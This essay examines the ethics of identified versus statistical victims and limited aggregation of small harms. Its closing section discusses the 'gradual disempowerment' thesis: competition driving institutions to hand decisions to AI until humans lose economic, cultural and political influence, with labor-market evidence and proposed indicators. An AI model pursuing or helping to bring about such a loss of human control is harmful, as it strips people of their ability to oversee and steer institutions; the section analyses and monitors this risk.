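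Żuradzki finds this distinction morally arbitrary. It would make the right choice of vaccine depend on whether failures come from the children's genes or from chance, even when the same number of children will die. The distinction would also be hard to use, because pollution deaths probably depend on both susceptibility and luck, and no city could find out how much each mattered before choosing a filter. In any case, Hare gives identified people very little priority. He holds that our duty to help two "merely statistical" people is stronger than our duty to help one identified person, so the city should still buy the filter.

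### Fairness in spreading risk

Nora's situation may seem unfair whether or not she has the strongest complaint. She has no chance of surviving without help, while each resident has a 99.999% chance of surviving this danger. The American philosopher Norman Daniels argued in 2012 that concentrated risk matters morally for this reason, and that the case for helping someone like Nora grows stronger as the risk to others is spread across more people.

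Żuradzki quotes Hare's reply that living is what matters, not having had a good chance of living. A resident who dies of bad water was likely to survive, but that hardly makes the resident better off than Nora. Żuradzki adds that sharing chances fairly can count against an identified person. Suppose five men will die unless you act, and you can save either Anthony, who is identified, or one of the other four at random. The second option gives four people a 25% chance each instead of guaranteeing one person's survival.

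Stefánsson develops a related idea, that an increase in someone's chance of survival is usually worth more when the chance is low. This is why Stefánsson would rescue the miner in the earlier example, where either choice would save about one life. For Nora to outweigh ten expected deaths, however, each percentage point added to the residents' chances would have to be worth less than a tenth of the average percentage point between no chance and certain survival. Stefánsson also suggests that increases may become more valuable again when a person is very close to certain survival, as the residents are. The argument could then favor the filter even more strongly than a simple count of lives does.

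### Attempts to limit the priority

Frick thinks that Nora's claim can be outweighed if enough other people would die. In a version of the mine case with a million miners, cutting their risk from 3% to 1% would save 20,000 lives, and Frick would let the trapped man die. On this account we owe the man a rescue, but other moral reasons, such as everyone else's well-being, can outweigh that obligation. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, similarly finds that ex ante contractualism fits our intuitions about many cases of prevention but may not be a complete ethics of risk.

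Rüger replies that ex post contractualists could rescue their own theory in the same way whenever it gives an unwelcome answer. The reply is fair, though many people think duties to individuals can be overridden when enough is at stake. The more practical problem is that Frick doesn't say how many lives this takes, so the city still doesn't know whether ten are enough.

Suikkanen proposes a middle position that starts from Scanlon's original ex post view and adds that people can object to having lived under a serious risk, even if it never harmed them. Suikkanen also uses a complaint that Scanlon already recognized, about being unable to rely on other people's assurances. Communities depend on an assurance that others will help in an emergency. A trapped miner whose colleagues spend the rescue money on safety equipment loses his life and is also left to die, whereas the future victims die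 in accidents. Suikkanen thinks this justifies the rescue when the safety equipment would save two lives on average.

With 20,000 lives at stake, Suikkanen would improve safety instead. The principle behind a decision has to apply to every similar decision, and a society that always chose rescue when so many other lives were at stake would expose everyone to serious danger throughout their lives. The miners who died could complain about that danger as well as about their deaths. Nora's case falls between these two, and Suikkanen's position does not settle it, because the answer depends on how much weight we give to risk and to abandonment. Suikkanen says some version of the view will match almost any conviction about when the larger group should take priority. This protects the view from counterexamples but makes it a poor guide for anyone who is undecided.

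The appeal to abandonment also explains why a rescue can matter to people other than the victim, because everyone in the city learns from Nora's treatment what to expect if they fall ill. But residents can also feel abandoned by a city that knowingly leaves their water unsafe, and no city can promise rescue at any price. If the benefit comes from what others see, a patient whose case never reached the newspapers would get less help than Nora.

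*Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) gives statistical victims more weight. In one of Francis's cases, we can save either Ted, a Californian, or 800 people who will be picked by lottery from eight million New Yorkers. The ex ante view favors Ted because each New Yorker faces only a 1-in-10,000 risk. Francis considers this a decisive objection to that view.

Francis starts from limited aggregation, the view that lesser harms can add up against a greater one only if each is serious enough by comparison. Francis argues that a small risk of death is serious enough, because the person at risk could lose as much as Ted. We still have to discount each claim by its probability when we add them up. In Nora's city, a million claims worth 1/100,000 of a life each add up to ten lives, so the filter is the better choice.

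The same calculation applies if the residents share a single danger, such as a 1-in-100,000 chance that a chemical spill will kill all of them. Many ex post views have trouble with this case because most likely nobody will die. Steuwer uses a similar example to argue that ex post views, too, can neglect statistical lives.

Francis's position still gives identified people one advantage. On this view, nobody should let Ted die to spare other people migraines, but enough migraines could outweigh the death of one Californian picked by chance, because each Californian faces only a tiny risk. Francis compares this with making in-flight entertainment systems, which may cause 100 to 330 deaths a year through air pollution. Few people think airlines must therefore do without screens. The case for closing a factory would seem much stronger if its waste were certain to kill several known people with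 a rare allergy. Whether small harms can ever add up to outweigh a death is a separate dispute.

### A sequence of decisions

Governments make many decisions like this one, and small risks accumulate. Suppose a city adopts 5,000 policies, each of which benefits all of its million residents but gives each of them a one-in-a-billion risk of death. Any one policy has about a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing anybody, but together they have a 99.3% chance of killing at least one person. An ex ante contractualist can accept this, because each resident receives 5,000 benefits in return for a total risk of about 5 in a million.

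The result of repeating the choice about Nora is much harder to accept. Suppose that every year a different resident needs an expensive operation, and paying for it means going without the filter that year. The ex ante view favors the operation each time. After 50 years the city has saved 50 patients, and about 500 other people have died from the water. At the start of any year, before anyone falls ill, each resident is ten times as likely to die from the water as to need the operation, so a standing policy of buying the filter would have given everyone a better chance of survival. The ex ante view therefore supports buying the filter when the city sets its policy, but paying for the operation once a patient appears.

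Frick addresses such conflicts with a decomposition test. According to Suikkanen, a procedure with several stages passes only if people can justify each voluntary act to everyone when they do it. Frick uses the test to reject a lottery that would pick a few people for painful and dangerous medical experiments. The lottery might improve everyone's prospects beforehand, but nobody could justify the experiment to an unwilling person on the operating table. The filter policy also fails the test once Nora falls ill.

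This makes the ex ante view consistent, but it leads to about 450 additional deaths over the 50 years. The lottery is also weak support for applying the test to rescues. As Suikkanen notes, forcing someone into an experiment violates that person's autonomy, and we can condemn it for that reason without thinking that every policy must be justifiable again at every stage. Refusing to pay for an operation does not violate autonomy in that way. Frick's supporters could reply that Nora never agreed to the policy. That is true, but the people who drank the water never agreed to go without a filter either.

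A case that Rüger aimed at a different part of Frick's view raises another problem for the test. Two vaccines are each certain to fail for a different thousand children, and nobody knows which children. We pick one vaccine at random. Before we use it, we learn the names of the thousand children it will not save. If we must now justify the next step to those children, we seem to have to switch to the other vaccine, whose victims are still unknown. Rüger calls this an unnecessary second lottery. It would condemn a thousand other children only because their names became known later.

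### How large a priority each view permits

The table applies each view to Nora and the filter, assuming that chance will decide which residents die.

| View | What the city should choose | Priority for an identified person |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante contractualism alone | Operation | Unlimited |
| Frick, with other moral reasons | Unclear | Large, but gives way to enough lives |
| Steuwer | Operation | Strong, but none if the other victims' fates are already settled |
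| Ex post contractualism | Filter | None in most versions |
| Suikkanen | Unclear | Can outweigh two expected deaths but not 20,000 |
| Stefánsson | Probably the filter | Can outweigh a somewhat greater number |
| Hare | Filter | Breaks ties |
| Francis | Filter | None between equal harms, though a limited priority could be added |

Only the ex ante views clearly support spending ten times as much per life on Nora, and accepting them means accepting the result in the 50-year sequence. The usual version also requires letting the hidden hostage die, which Steuwer avoids by giving a full complaint to anyone whose fate is already settled. A smaller priority for identified people is easier to defend. A government could reasonably choose a rescue when prevention would save the same number of lives, and perhaps when prevention would save one or two more, because the person in danger has no other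 hope and would otherwise be left to die.

Rüger points out that under Frick's argument, people get priority because their claims are stronger, not because somebody has identified them. A patient known only by a hospital number has the same claim as Nora if the danger is the same. The arguments also apply only while the person can still be saved. When a government passes a law after someone's death has become famous, the law protects future victims, who are statistical victims like the residents with the unsafe water. None of these views gives that law priority over another that would prevent more deaths.

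## Whether many small losses can outweigh a few large ones

The billing error in the earlier example cost a million people one dollar each. Philosophers disagree about whether any number of losses that small can matter more than one person's life.

Tomlin (2017) describes three positions in *On Limited Aggregation*. Supporters of pure aggregation always add up people's losses, so they would let one person die to prevent enough mild headaches. Supporters of anti-aggregation never add losses across people, so they would help whoever has the most at stake, even if a billion other people became paralyzed as a result. Supporters of limited aggregation would let one person die to save enough people from paralysis, but not to prevent mild headaches, however many there were.

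In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon gave a well-known example against always adding up losses. Jones, who works at a television station, is trapped under equipment that is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Freeing him now would mean shutting down the transmitter for 15 minutes during a World Cup football match, which will not end for another hour. Scanlon thinks we should free Jones at once, however many people are watching. Someone who adds up losses first needs to know the size of the audience. If an hour of shocks is as bad as ten million people each missing 15 minutes of the match, that person would leave Jones trapped until the match ends when 20 million people are watching.

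Refusing to add losses together also has unwelcome results. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) considers a principle under which doctors would give one patient 20 more years of life instead of giving five more years to each of a thousand others. The thousand would lose 5,000 years between them, and Parfit thinks they could reasonably reject the principle. Scanlon allowed for such cases by letting numbers count when the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. But Tomlin notes that this exception is hard to fit into Scanlon's theory, which lets people object only on their own behalf.

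### Voorhoeve's rule

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned the idea of relevance into a rule for deciding whom to help:

1. Measure the strength of each person's claim. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off the person would be without it.
2. Compare each claim with the strongest claim that competes with it, and discard it if it is too weak by comparison.
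3. Add up the claims that remain for each option.
4. Choose the option with the largest total.

Suppose a hospital can treat only one of the three groups in the table. The strengths of the groups' claims are invented, and a claim counts if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim.

| Harm prevented | People | Strength of each claim | Total | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
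| Death | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Paralysis | 5 | 400 | 2,000 | Yes |
| Headache for a day | 50 million | 0.1 | 5 million | No |

Under Voorhoeve's rule, the hospital should save the five people from paralysis. Under pure aggregation, it should treat the 50 million people with headaches, and under anti-aggregation, it should save the person who is dying.

Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, asks what people could permissibly do if the choice were their own, rather than using a fixed ratio like one-tenth. Someone may use their own resources to avoid paralysis even if a stranger dies who could have been saved, but may not do so to avoid a headache. Steuwer explains in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals* that this matters because someone who would have had to give up their own headache cure to save the stranger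 can't complain when a hospital saves the stranger instead of curing the headache.

Many people seem to share these judgments. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. About 64% thought that enough cases of paralysis could outweigh a young adult's life but that no number of headaches could. Another 31% would save the life in both cases, and 4% thought that enough of either harm could outweigh the life.

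Some critics reply that these judgments are unreliable because nobody can imagine such vast numbers. *The Relevance View* (Mann, 2026) defends the judgments against this objection. Experiments on numbers of victims give the critics some support, since people who see a single appeal often care little whether it would help a few victims or many. But most people in Voorhoeve's survey did let the number of people facing paralysis count against saving a life, so they were not simply ignoring scale.

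The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that public health systems treat many minor ailments instead of spending everything on grave ones, and that few people protest. Voorhoeve answers that minor ailments sometimes become dangerous. Taxpayers may also pay more for a system that covers minor ailments, in which case treating a cold takes nothing from a dying patient. Oregon's Medicaid budget was unlikely to grow in this way, and people did protest when the state's first list ranked tooth capping above appendectomy.

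### From one death to a million headaches

The philosopher Alastair Norcross argued that anyone who accepts some of these trade-offs can be led, step by step, to accept that preventing enough headaches outweighs saving a life. Suppose that each harm in a series is one-fifth as serious as the one before it but affects ten times as many people. Each harm is serious enough to count against the one before, and the total harm doubles at every step. After six steps, a million people each have a claim with a strength of only 0.064, weaker than the headache claims in the table.

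If each group should take priority over the one before, it seems that the million should take priority over the person who is dying. But Voorhoeve's rule favors the dying person when we compare the two directly, so its recommendations form a cycle.

Tomlin does not think this is a serious problem, because what we ought to choose can depend on the alternatives. Even someone who cares only about total happiness can end up in such a circle. Suppose three people want the same prize, and one of them would be miserable only if a particular rival won. That person's misery can change who should win when those two compete, without changing who should win in the other pairings.

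Norcross also objected that the rule lets people affect a decision even though they will not be saved either way. In Voorhoeve's version of the case, we can save one person from death, a thousand from paralysis or a billion from losing a finger. Losing a finger counts against paralysis but not against death. If the dying person can be saved, the rule requires saving the thousand. If that person can't be reached, it requires saving the billion.

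Voorhoeve replies with an everyday example. Suppose you have a spare room and could take in an asylum seeker. This would be generous but is not your duty, and you decide against it. Then an old friend who once hosted you for a long visit asks to stay, and you had promised to return the favor. You may not break the promise just to keep your privacy, but you may break it to house the asylum seeker, so you take in the asylum seeker. Your friend's request changed your decision even though you refused it.

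The example shows that an option we reject can reasonably affect what we choose. It is less convincing when applied to the dying person, who gains nothing from this gesture of respect, while a billion other people each lose a finger.

### Adding and combining groups

Tomlin was willing to accept limited aggregation until he considered groups whose members face different harms. Suppose a rescuer can save either one dying person or ten people facing severe disability, and the ten only just take priority. Suppose also that mild disability counts against severe disability but not against death. Now one person facing mild disability joins the dying person, and a billion people facing mild disability join the ten.

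The rule discards the billion people's claims because they compete with a dying person's. The person added to the dying person's side competes only with people facing disability, so that one claim counts and could decide whom to save. The rescuer would then have to abandon the ten people and the billion who joined them.

We could avoid this by comparing every claim with the strongest one on either side, but that creates a different problem. Tomlin imagines a lifeboat crew on its way to save 100 people from mild disability instead of ten from severe disability. The crew then learns that someone with the 100 is dying. Compared with that death, the 100 mild disabilities no longer count, but the ten severe disabilities still count and together outweigh the death. The crew therefore has to turn around because the group it was about to save includes someone in even greater danger.

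Joe Horton argued in 2018 that combining groups creates a fatal dilemma for every limited aggregation view. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, illustrates the dilemma with an example in which four lost limbs match one life and four lost fingers match one case of paralysis, but no number of lost fingers can outweigh a life.

| Choice | What a limited view favors |
|---|---|
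| One life, or five people's limbs | The limbs |
| 100 people from paralysis, or 1,000 people's fingers | The fingers |
| One life and 100 people from paralysis, or five people's limbs and 1,000 people's fingers | The life and the 100 people |

In the last choice, the two losing groups are combined, and together they win. A limited view could avoid this result by favoring the limbs and fingers, but that would be worse. We would save one life rather than 1,000 fingers. It would be absurd to save the fingers instead because 100 people facing paralysis had joined the dying person and only five people facing the loss of a limb had joined the other side.

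Hart accepts that two groups that lose separately can win when combined, much as a football team can win by playing better together even if its opponent has the better player in every position. For the last choice in the table, Hart proposes matching each claim with the closest one in strength. The lost limbs are then balanced against cases of paralysis, so nothing outweighs the death and the fingers do not count. The recommendations can therefore follow from a principle, although it is more complicated than Voorhoeve's.

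Steuwer also balances individual claims against one another, starting with the strongest. A person with a strong claim can veto the use of much weaker claims if those claims would prevent that person's rescue. Hart thinks Steuwer's view still has a version of the problem with the 1,000 fingers.

In *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, Liao and Lim (2024) replace the comparison with a fixed threshold. Harms above it affect things people need for a good life, such as the ability to think or move about. These harms can all be added together, and harms below the threshold never count against them. This avoids the circle and the lifeboat problem, but Liao and Lim put the loss of a finger and a very bad case of flu above the threshold. Enough cases of flu could therefore outweigh a death, which many supporters of limited aggregation would find hard to accept.

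Budgets raise another difficulty. Tomlin imagines a hospital with $1 million, two patients who each need a $500,000 operation to survive, and a billion people who each need a headache pill costing a tenth of a cent. The hospital could afford to help any two of these people, but not all of them. No two individual claims therefore compete in Voorhoeve's sense, so strictly speaking the rule does not cover this case, though the case is closer to how governments spend money than a choice between two fixed groups is.

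### Harms too small to notice

Some losses are too small for the person who suffers them to notice. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom turns a switch a thousand times to hurt his own victim. Each turn makes no noticeable difference, but together they cause severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but each torturer can now truthfully say that nobody would notice if he stopped.

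Parfit thought these "harmless torturers" were acting just as wrongly as before. One explanation is that pain can get worse without the victim noticing. Another is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself.

Philosophers still disagree about whether each contribution matters. In 2011 Shelly Kagan argued that if a victim's pain goes from mild to severe, at least one of the steps must make a difference the victim could report. If only one press in a hundred has such an effect, each torturer has a 1-in-100 chance of causing it, and so has a reason to stop. Julia Nefsky replied that a victim might report a change even if no single press made the pain feel different.

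Limited aggregation has trouble with this case even if every press does a little harm. Suppose that severe pain is a loss of 200 units on the scale used for the hospital, so each victim loses 0.2 units per press, and that pressing the button also cures the torturer's sprained ankle, a benefit of 5 units. The harm to each victim is less than a tenth of that benefit, so it doesn't count under the rule and the torturer may press. After a thousand torturers have each pressed once, their ankles are healed and a thousand people are in severe pain. Adding up the harm would have ruled out the first press, because the victims lose 200 units in total.

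Voorhoeve could reply that his rule is about whom to help and was never meant to permit torture. Harming people usually needs a stronger justification than failing to help them. But the same arithmetic applies if a thousand doctors each choose between curing one ankle and slightly reducing the pain of a thousand patients.

### One choice or many

Parfit also argued that ignoring small losses can make everyone worse off. *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012), a blog post, quotes his example of a community of just over a million people. For each member in turn, the community can give that person an extra year of life or give everyone else an extra minute. If it always chooses the year, each member gains one year but misses out on a million minutes, or nearly two years, so everyone ends up about a year worse off.

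A commenter on the post objected that a series of acts can be wrong even if each act alone would be acceptable. For example, fifty doses of a painkiller in fifty minutes would be dangerous, but one dose would not. The author replied that the doses affect one another, whereas a minute of life is worth the same however many other minutes the person has gained or lost.

In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu describes three decisions about people on different islands. On Monday you can save two lives or 40 arms, on Tuesday 80 arms or 1,600 fingers, and on Wednesday 3,200 fingers or one life. Suppose that 20 arms outweigh a life and 20 fingers outweigh an arm, but no number of fingers outweighs a life. If you judge each day separately, you will save 40 arms, 1,600 fingers and one life. The opposite choices would save twice as many lives, arms and fingers.

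Wu does not think this refutes limited aggregation. We can judge each choice by its own effects or judge the whole plan, and Wu argues these two approaches also conflict in other parts of ethics. In Warren Quinn's example, you receive $10,000 each time you let a machine increase your pain by a barely noticeable amount. Each increase seems worth accepting, but after a thousand you would have $10 million but be in agony. Wu suggests we might judge choices separately when each affects different people, as on the islands, but judge the whole plan when the choices repeatedly affect the same people.

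That distinction could matter a lot to a government. Suppose each of 200 policies would save one person from death but take half a unit of well-being from each of the same ten million people. If the government adopts all of them, it will save 200 people, and each of the ten million will lose 100 units. The table uses the hospital's scale, on which a claim against death has a strength of 1,000 and other claims count only if they are at least a tenth as strong.

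| View | Judging each policy separately | Judging all 200 together |
|---|---|---|
| Pure aggregation | Reject: 5 million units lost to save 1,000 | Reject: 1 billion units lost to save 200,000 |
| Anti-aggregation | Adopt: 1,000 is more than 0.5 | Adopt: 1,000 is more than 100 |
| Voorhoeve's rule | Adopt: losses of 0.5 do not count | Reject: losses of 100 just count |
| Fixed threshold | Adopt if 0.5 is below the threshold | Depends on whether 100 is above it |

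Voorhoeve's rule gives opposite answers because no single policy takes enough from anyone to count. The rule gives more weight to people who are already badly off, so it would treat the losses from the last policy as somewhat more serious than those from the first. But that extra weight would have to be enormous for a loss of half a unit to count against a death. A fixed threshold might do better if one of the policies took something essential from people, such as the ability to support themselves. Even then, the loss would count against only that policy, although the other 199 contributed just as much to it.

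Judging the policies together seems right in this example. If the government doesn't know which 200 of the ten million it would save, each person would be giving up 100 units for a 1-in-50,000 chance of gaining 1,000, which is worth 0.02 units. Tomlin similarly suggests that limited views should apply to a policy or sequence of decisions, because a lifetime of untreated minor ailments may be serious enough to count against a death even if no single ailment is.

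It is harder to say which decisions belong together. Hart would treat choices as one decision when making one limits what we can do in another. By that test, 200 laws competing for a single budget might count as one decision, but 200 independent laws would not, even if they all took something from the same people. Wu's suggestion handles independent laws better, but a government passing the first one may not know whether the other 199 will follow. Horton objects to judging the whole plan because the right choice today would then depend on whether the decision-maker lives long enough to make the later ones. A legislature could partly avoid the problem by keeping a running total of what each group has lost and judging every new law against that total, though it would still have to decide how far back to start.

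Even with such a total, a limited view would not count every small loss. If each of the 200 policies affected a different ten million people, the combined loss would still be a billion units, but nobody would lose more than half a unit. Under Voorhoeve's rule, the government would then disregard all of these losses, even if it judged the policies together.

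## AI disempowerment: whether its victims can be named

A company that automates one department, or a ministry that replaces one office with software, takes very little from anyone outside it. As with the 200 policies, the total could matter even if no single step does. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that such steps could add up to a permanent loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. If this is right, it would be hard to identify any particular victim, even though nearly everyone would be one.

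### Why institutions might stop serving people

People influence institutions openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people may have a greater, less visible influence because institutions cannot function without them. Companies need workers, and wages have made up about 60% of US national income for more than a century. Workers spend their wages, so companies make what people want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and rely mostly on people obeying the law voluntarily. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers to spread them, which has limited the damage they could do.

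AI could weaken each of these ties. Workers would lose wages and the power to strike, and companies would have less reason to serve customers with little money. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would need its citizens less, as governments with large oil revenues already do. Automated forces might obey an order to fire on a crowd, which police officers and soldiers can refuse. Laws could become so complex that nobody could follow them without an AI system. AI could also produce and select most of what people read and watch.

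Competition would be enough to cause this, even if no AI system sought power. A company that kept humans in charge of every decision would lose business to one that did not. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* adds that the first people to hand decisions to AI would succeed, for example by making higher profits or winning an election, and their rivals would copy them.

In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might be richer than they are today but make fewer and fewer decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they could struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

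### Doubts about the thesis

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to owners of capital, who are human, and that if AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. Wealth would become very concentrated, but humanity as a whole would not lose control of it. The notes also question why the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would let themselves lose power when honest AI advisers could warn them. They estimate that everyone losing power while AI systems do what their makers intend is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

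Kulveit and colleagues caution against relying on ownership to keep power, citing the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the notes give good reasons to think some people would probably keep their influence. Even if a few thousand owners and officials kept their power, billions of other people would still lose theirs, so this changes the thesis less than it might seem to.

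Another reason for doubt is that democracies spend heavily on retired people, partly because they vote. Formal rights can evidently protect people whose labor nobody needs, at least while people whose labor still matters support those rights.

Critics also say that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that capable AI could help. That depends on somebody noticing the problem while still being able to act on it. Robodebt's victims had the government's demands in writing, and stopping the program still took years. Other doubts concern the premises. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Handing decisions to AI systems might also be an improvement if they were fairer and more competent than the officials they replaced. 80,000 Hours considers the problem potentially very important but is very uncertain how likely it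 is.

### Five reasons a victim is hard to name

Sometimes we know who was harmed but can't tell whether AI caused the harm. Suppose an insurance clerk loses her job a month after her employer buys an AI system. The employer may say that AI has replaced her when it would have cut her job anyway. Gizmodo reports that critics have accused companies of using AI as a scapegoat for layoffs. An employer could also hide the real reason. Internal emails and budgets might show why the job was cut, but the clerk cannot see them.

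Other causes show up only in totals. If employers across an industry hire fewer beginners, economists may be able to show that AI is the cause, but no employer has a record of who would have filled the jobs it never advertised.

People can also lose something without knowing it. A bank might use AI to decide which customers to offer a cheaper loan. The customers it passes over receive no letter and have no reason to complain, although the bank could list them in minutes. Someone whose political opinions have shifted during months of conversation with a chatbot may likewise believe the new opinions are entirely their own.

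If a government came to depend more on AI companies than on its citizens, and every citizen's influence shrank by the same amount, researchers would have no unaffected citizens to compare the victims with. They could compare the country with its own past or with countries that have adopted less AI, but many other things would differ too. A citizen would also have trouble showing standing to sue.

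Some victims of AI disempowerment are not born yet. A woman born in 2070 might grow up in a country where strikes and protests no longer work, but she cannot testify about it now. AI will also affect which couples meet and when they have children, so she might not have existed without it. If she would otherwise never have lived, it is hard to say that AI made her worse off. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

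Better records could identify the clerk and the bank's customers as victims, and better statistics could show how many beginners missed out on a job. But Kulveit and colleagues worry most about a loss of political influence that everyone shares and about losses to future generations, and neither records nor statistics would help much with those.

### A hiring example

Suppose that 100,000 people apply for entry-level jobs in an industry each year. Employers used to hire 60,000 of them, but since adopting AI they hire only 50,000. Ten thousand people have lost a job to AI. However, employers rejected 50,000 people, and 40,000 of those would have failed to get a job anyway. For a rejected applicant picked at random, the chance that AI made the difference is

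10,000 / 50,000 = 20%.

This is the attributable fraction again, applied to rejections instead of deaths. As in the pollutant example, a court that required a probability above one-half would deny every claim.

The calculation depends on what employers would have done without AI. In each row below, hiring falls from 60,000 to 50,000.

| What else happened | Would have been hired without AI | Rejected because of AI | Chance for a rejected applicant |
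|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 10,000 | 20% |
| A weaker economy also cut hiring | 54,000 | 4,000 | 8% |
| AI also changed which applicants employers prefer | 60,000 | 15,000 | 30% |

In the last row, 5,000 people get jobs they would not have got before, perhaps because they are good at using AI. They take the places of 5,000 others, who join the 10,000 whose jobs have disappeared. The fall in hiring therefore understates how many people AI has shut out.

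The 20% is also an average. If one employer did all the hiring and ranked applicants by a fixed score, the victims would be those ranked from 50,001 to 60,000, and the employer could name them. But thousands of employers hire without a common ranking, so nobody can name the victims. Some rejected applicants will also find work elsewhere within weeks, so 10,000 lost jobs may ruin far fewer than 10,000 careers.

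### What the labor data show

In the real labor market, the 60,000 is the hardest number to find. One way to estimate it is to extend an old trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report concludes that the missing workers were never hired, rather than laid off. The estimate includes the effects of everything that has changed since 2019, and the report's researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

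Another way is to compare occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Young workers in exposed occupations are therefore 19% below where they would be if they had kept pace:

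1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19.

There was no comparable gap among experienced workers, and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them.

The 19% is a gap in employment between two groups of occupations, not a count of lost jobs. If a graduate who would have become a programmer becomes a care worker instead, employment falls in the first group and rises in the second, so the gap widens even though the graduate is working.

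Economists also disagree about the cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026) rejected AI as the explanation for an earlier version of these results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply to such doubts that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked and is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks. But they also report that the gap shrinks when they adjust for education, that part of it began before ChatGPT, and that it is smaller in national surveys. They do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

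Evidence from other countries is similarly mixed. In Canada, employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 in occupations both exposed and not exposed to AI, according to *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026). The Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations had risen since 2019, mainly because unemployed people had more trouble finding work there, but that period starts three years before ChatGPT's release. *The Weakest Link*, a CSLS report on young Canadians, says a slowing economy is clearly part of the reason for their difficulties.

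*Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for France's central bank, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. But fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment did not differ significantly between companies that used AI intensively and other companies. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concluded that research could not yet determine AI's total effect on jobs.

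These findings conflict less than they appear to. A company can hire fewer people and stay the same size if fewer people leave, so young applicants may be worse off even when total employment looks healthy. The American, Canadian and French evidence, along with an Irish government report that Gizmodo describes, points to changes in hiring more than layoffs. AI has probably reduced hiring of beginners in some occupations, but nobody knows whether it accounts for most of the fall or only a little. If the pattern continues, most people who lose work to AI will be applicants who cannot tell why they were rejected, rather than employees with a dismissal letter.

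### Whether a named person can stand for the general loss

Campaigners could still choose someone whose story is clear. The parents of teenagers who died after using chatbots have already affected legislation, but those deaths are a different harm from a loss of influence. The harms to displaced workers, artists and people refused by an automated system are closer to disempowerment.

A displaced worker can be identified by name, along with the date she lost her job and the wages she lost. Her story leaves out the applicants whom nobody hired. It also makes replacing her income seem like the remedy, though that may not restore what she lost. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who live on state payments depend on the government, while the government no longer depends on their taxes. A country could compensate every displaced worker generously and still leave them all with less political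 influence. Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, would put full employment ahead of cash payments. Irwin and Brown quote him arguing that tight job markets give workers options and let them demand better conditions. Full employment would preserve some of workers' leverage as well as their income.

Artists can point to particular works and lost commissions. Many of those who have sued AI companies object mainly to the use of their work in training, and a license fee could settle that complaint. A fee would not help audiences who increasingly read and watch what AI systems have made and chosen for them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a possible future for human culture to the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America today, whose artists produce remarkable work although their cultures have little influence on the states around them. A successful artist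 could therefore be a misleading example, because individual careers can go well while human culture loses influence.

Bill Baine, the man whose face an American unemployment program failed to recognize, shows what it is like when no human will make a decision. Thomas and Bartolo report that for weeks his screen showed a wait of 2 hours and 47 minutes to speak to someone. He got his benefits only after a journalist suggested that his internet connection was the problem and that he try a library computer in another town. But the system in his case worked badly. If the software had recognized everyone, there would have been no story, and the program would still have needed fewer officials who could question a rule or make an exception. As automated systems improve, they may produce fewer victims like Baine while taking over more of the government's work.

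None of these cases shows a loss of political influence. Baine, the worker and the artist can all still vote. The closest example might be the leader of a strike that fails because the employer keeps operating with AI. She could be named, and the cause would be fairly clear. Yet most people would probably see her story as one union's defeat, since workers have always lost some strikes. To show a general decline, a reporter would have to add figures comparing how often strikes succeed now with how often they did before.

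### Responses that need no victim

Governments could measure human influence directly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Researchers could also track how much popular content people create, how complex laws are, and whether voters still affect policy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues already publish regular indicators of AI's effects on employment, which could be included.

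Some obvious indicators of disempowerment could mislead. In one scenario that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as AI makes workers more productive, then collapse before automation is complete. A government that watched only wages would get little warning. Laws can become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI, so their complexity is not a reliable indicator either. And if a manager accepts 95% of an AI system's suggestions, the percentage alone does not show whether the manager is using a good tool or has stopped making decisions.

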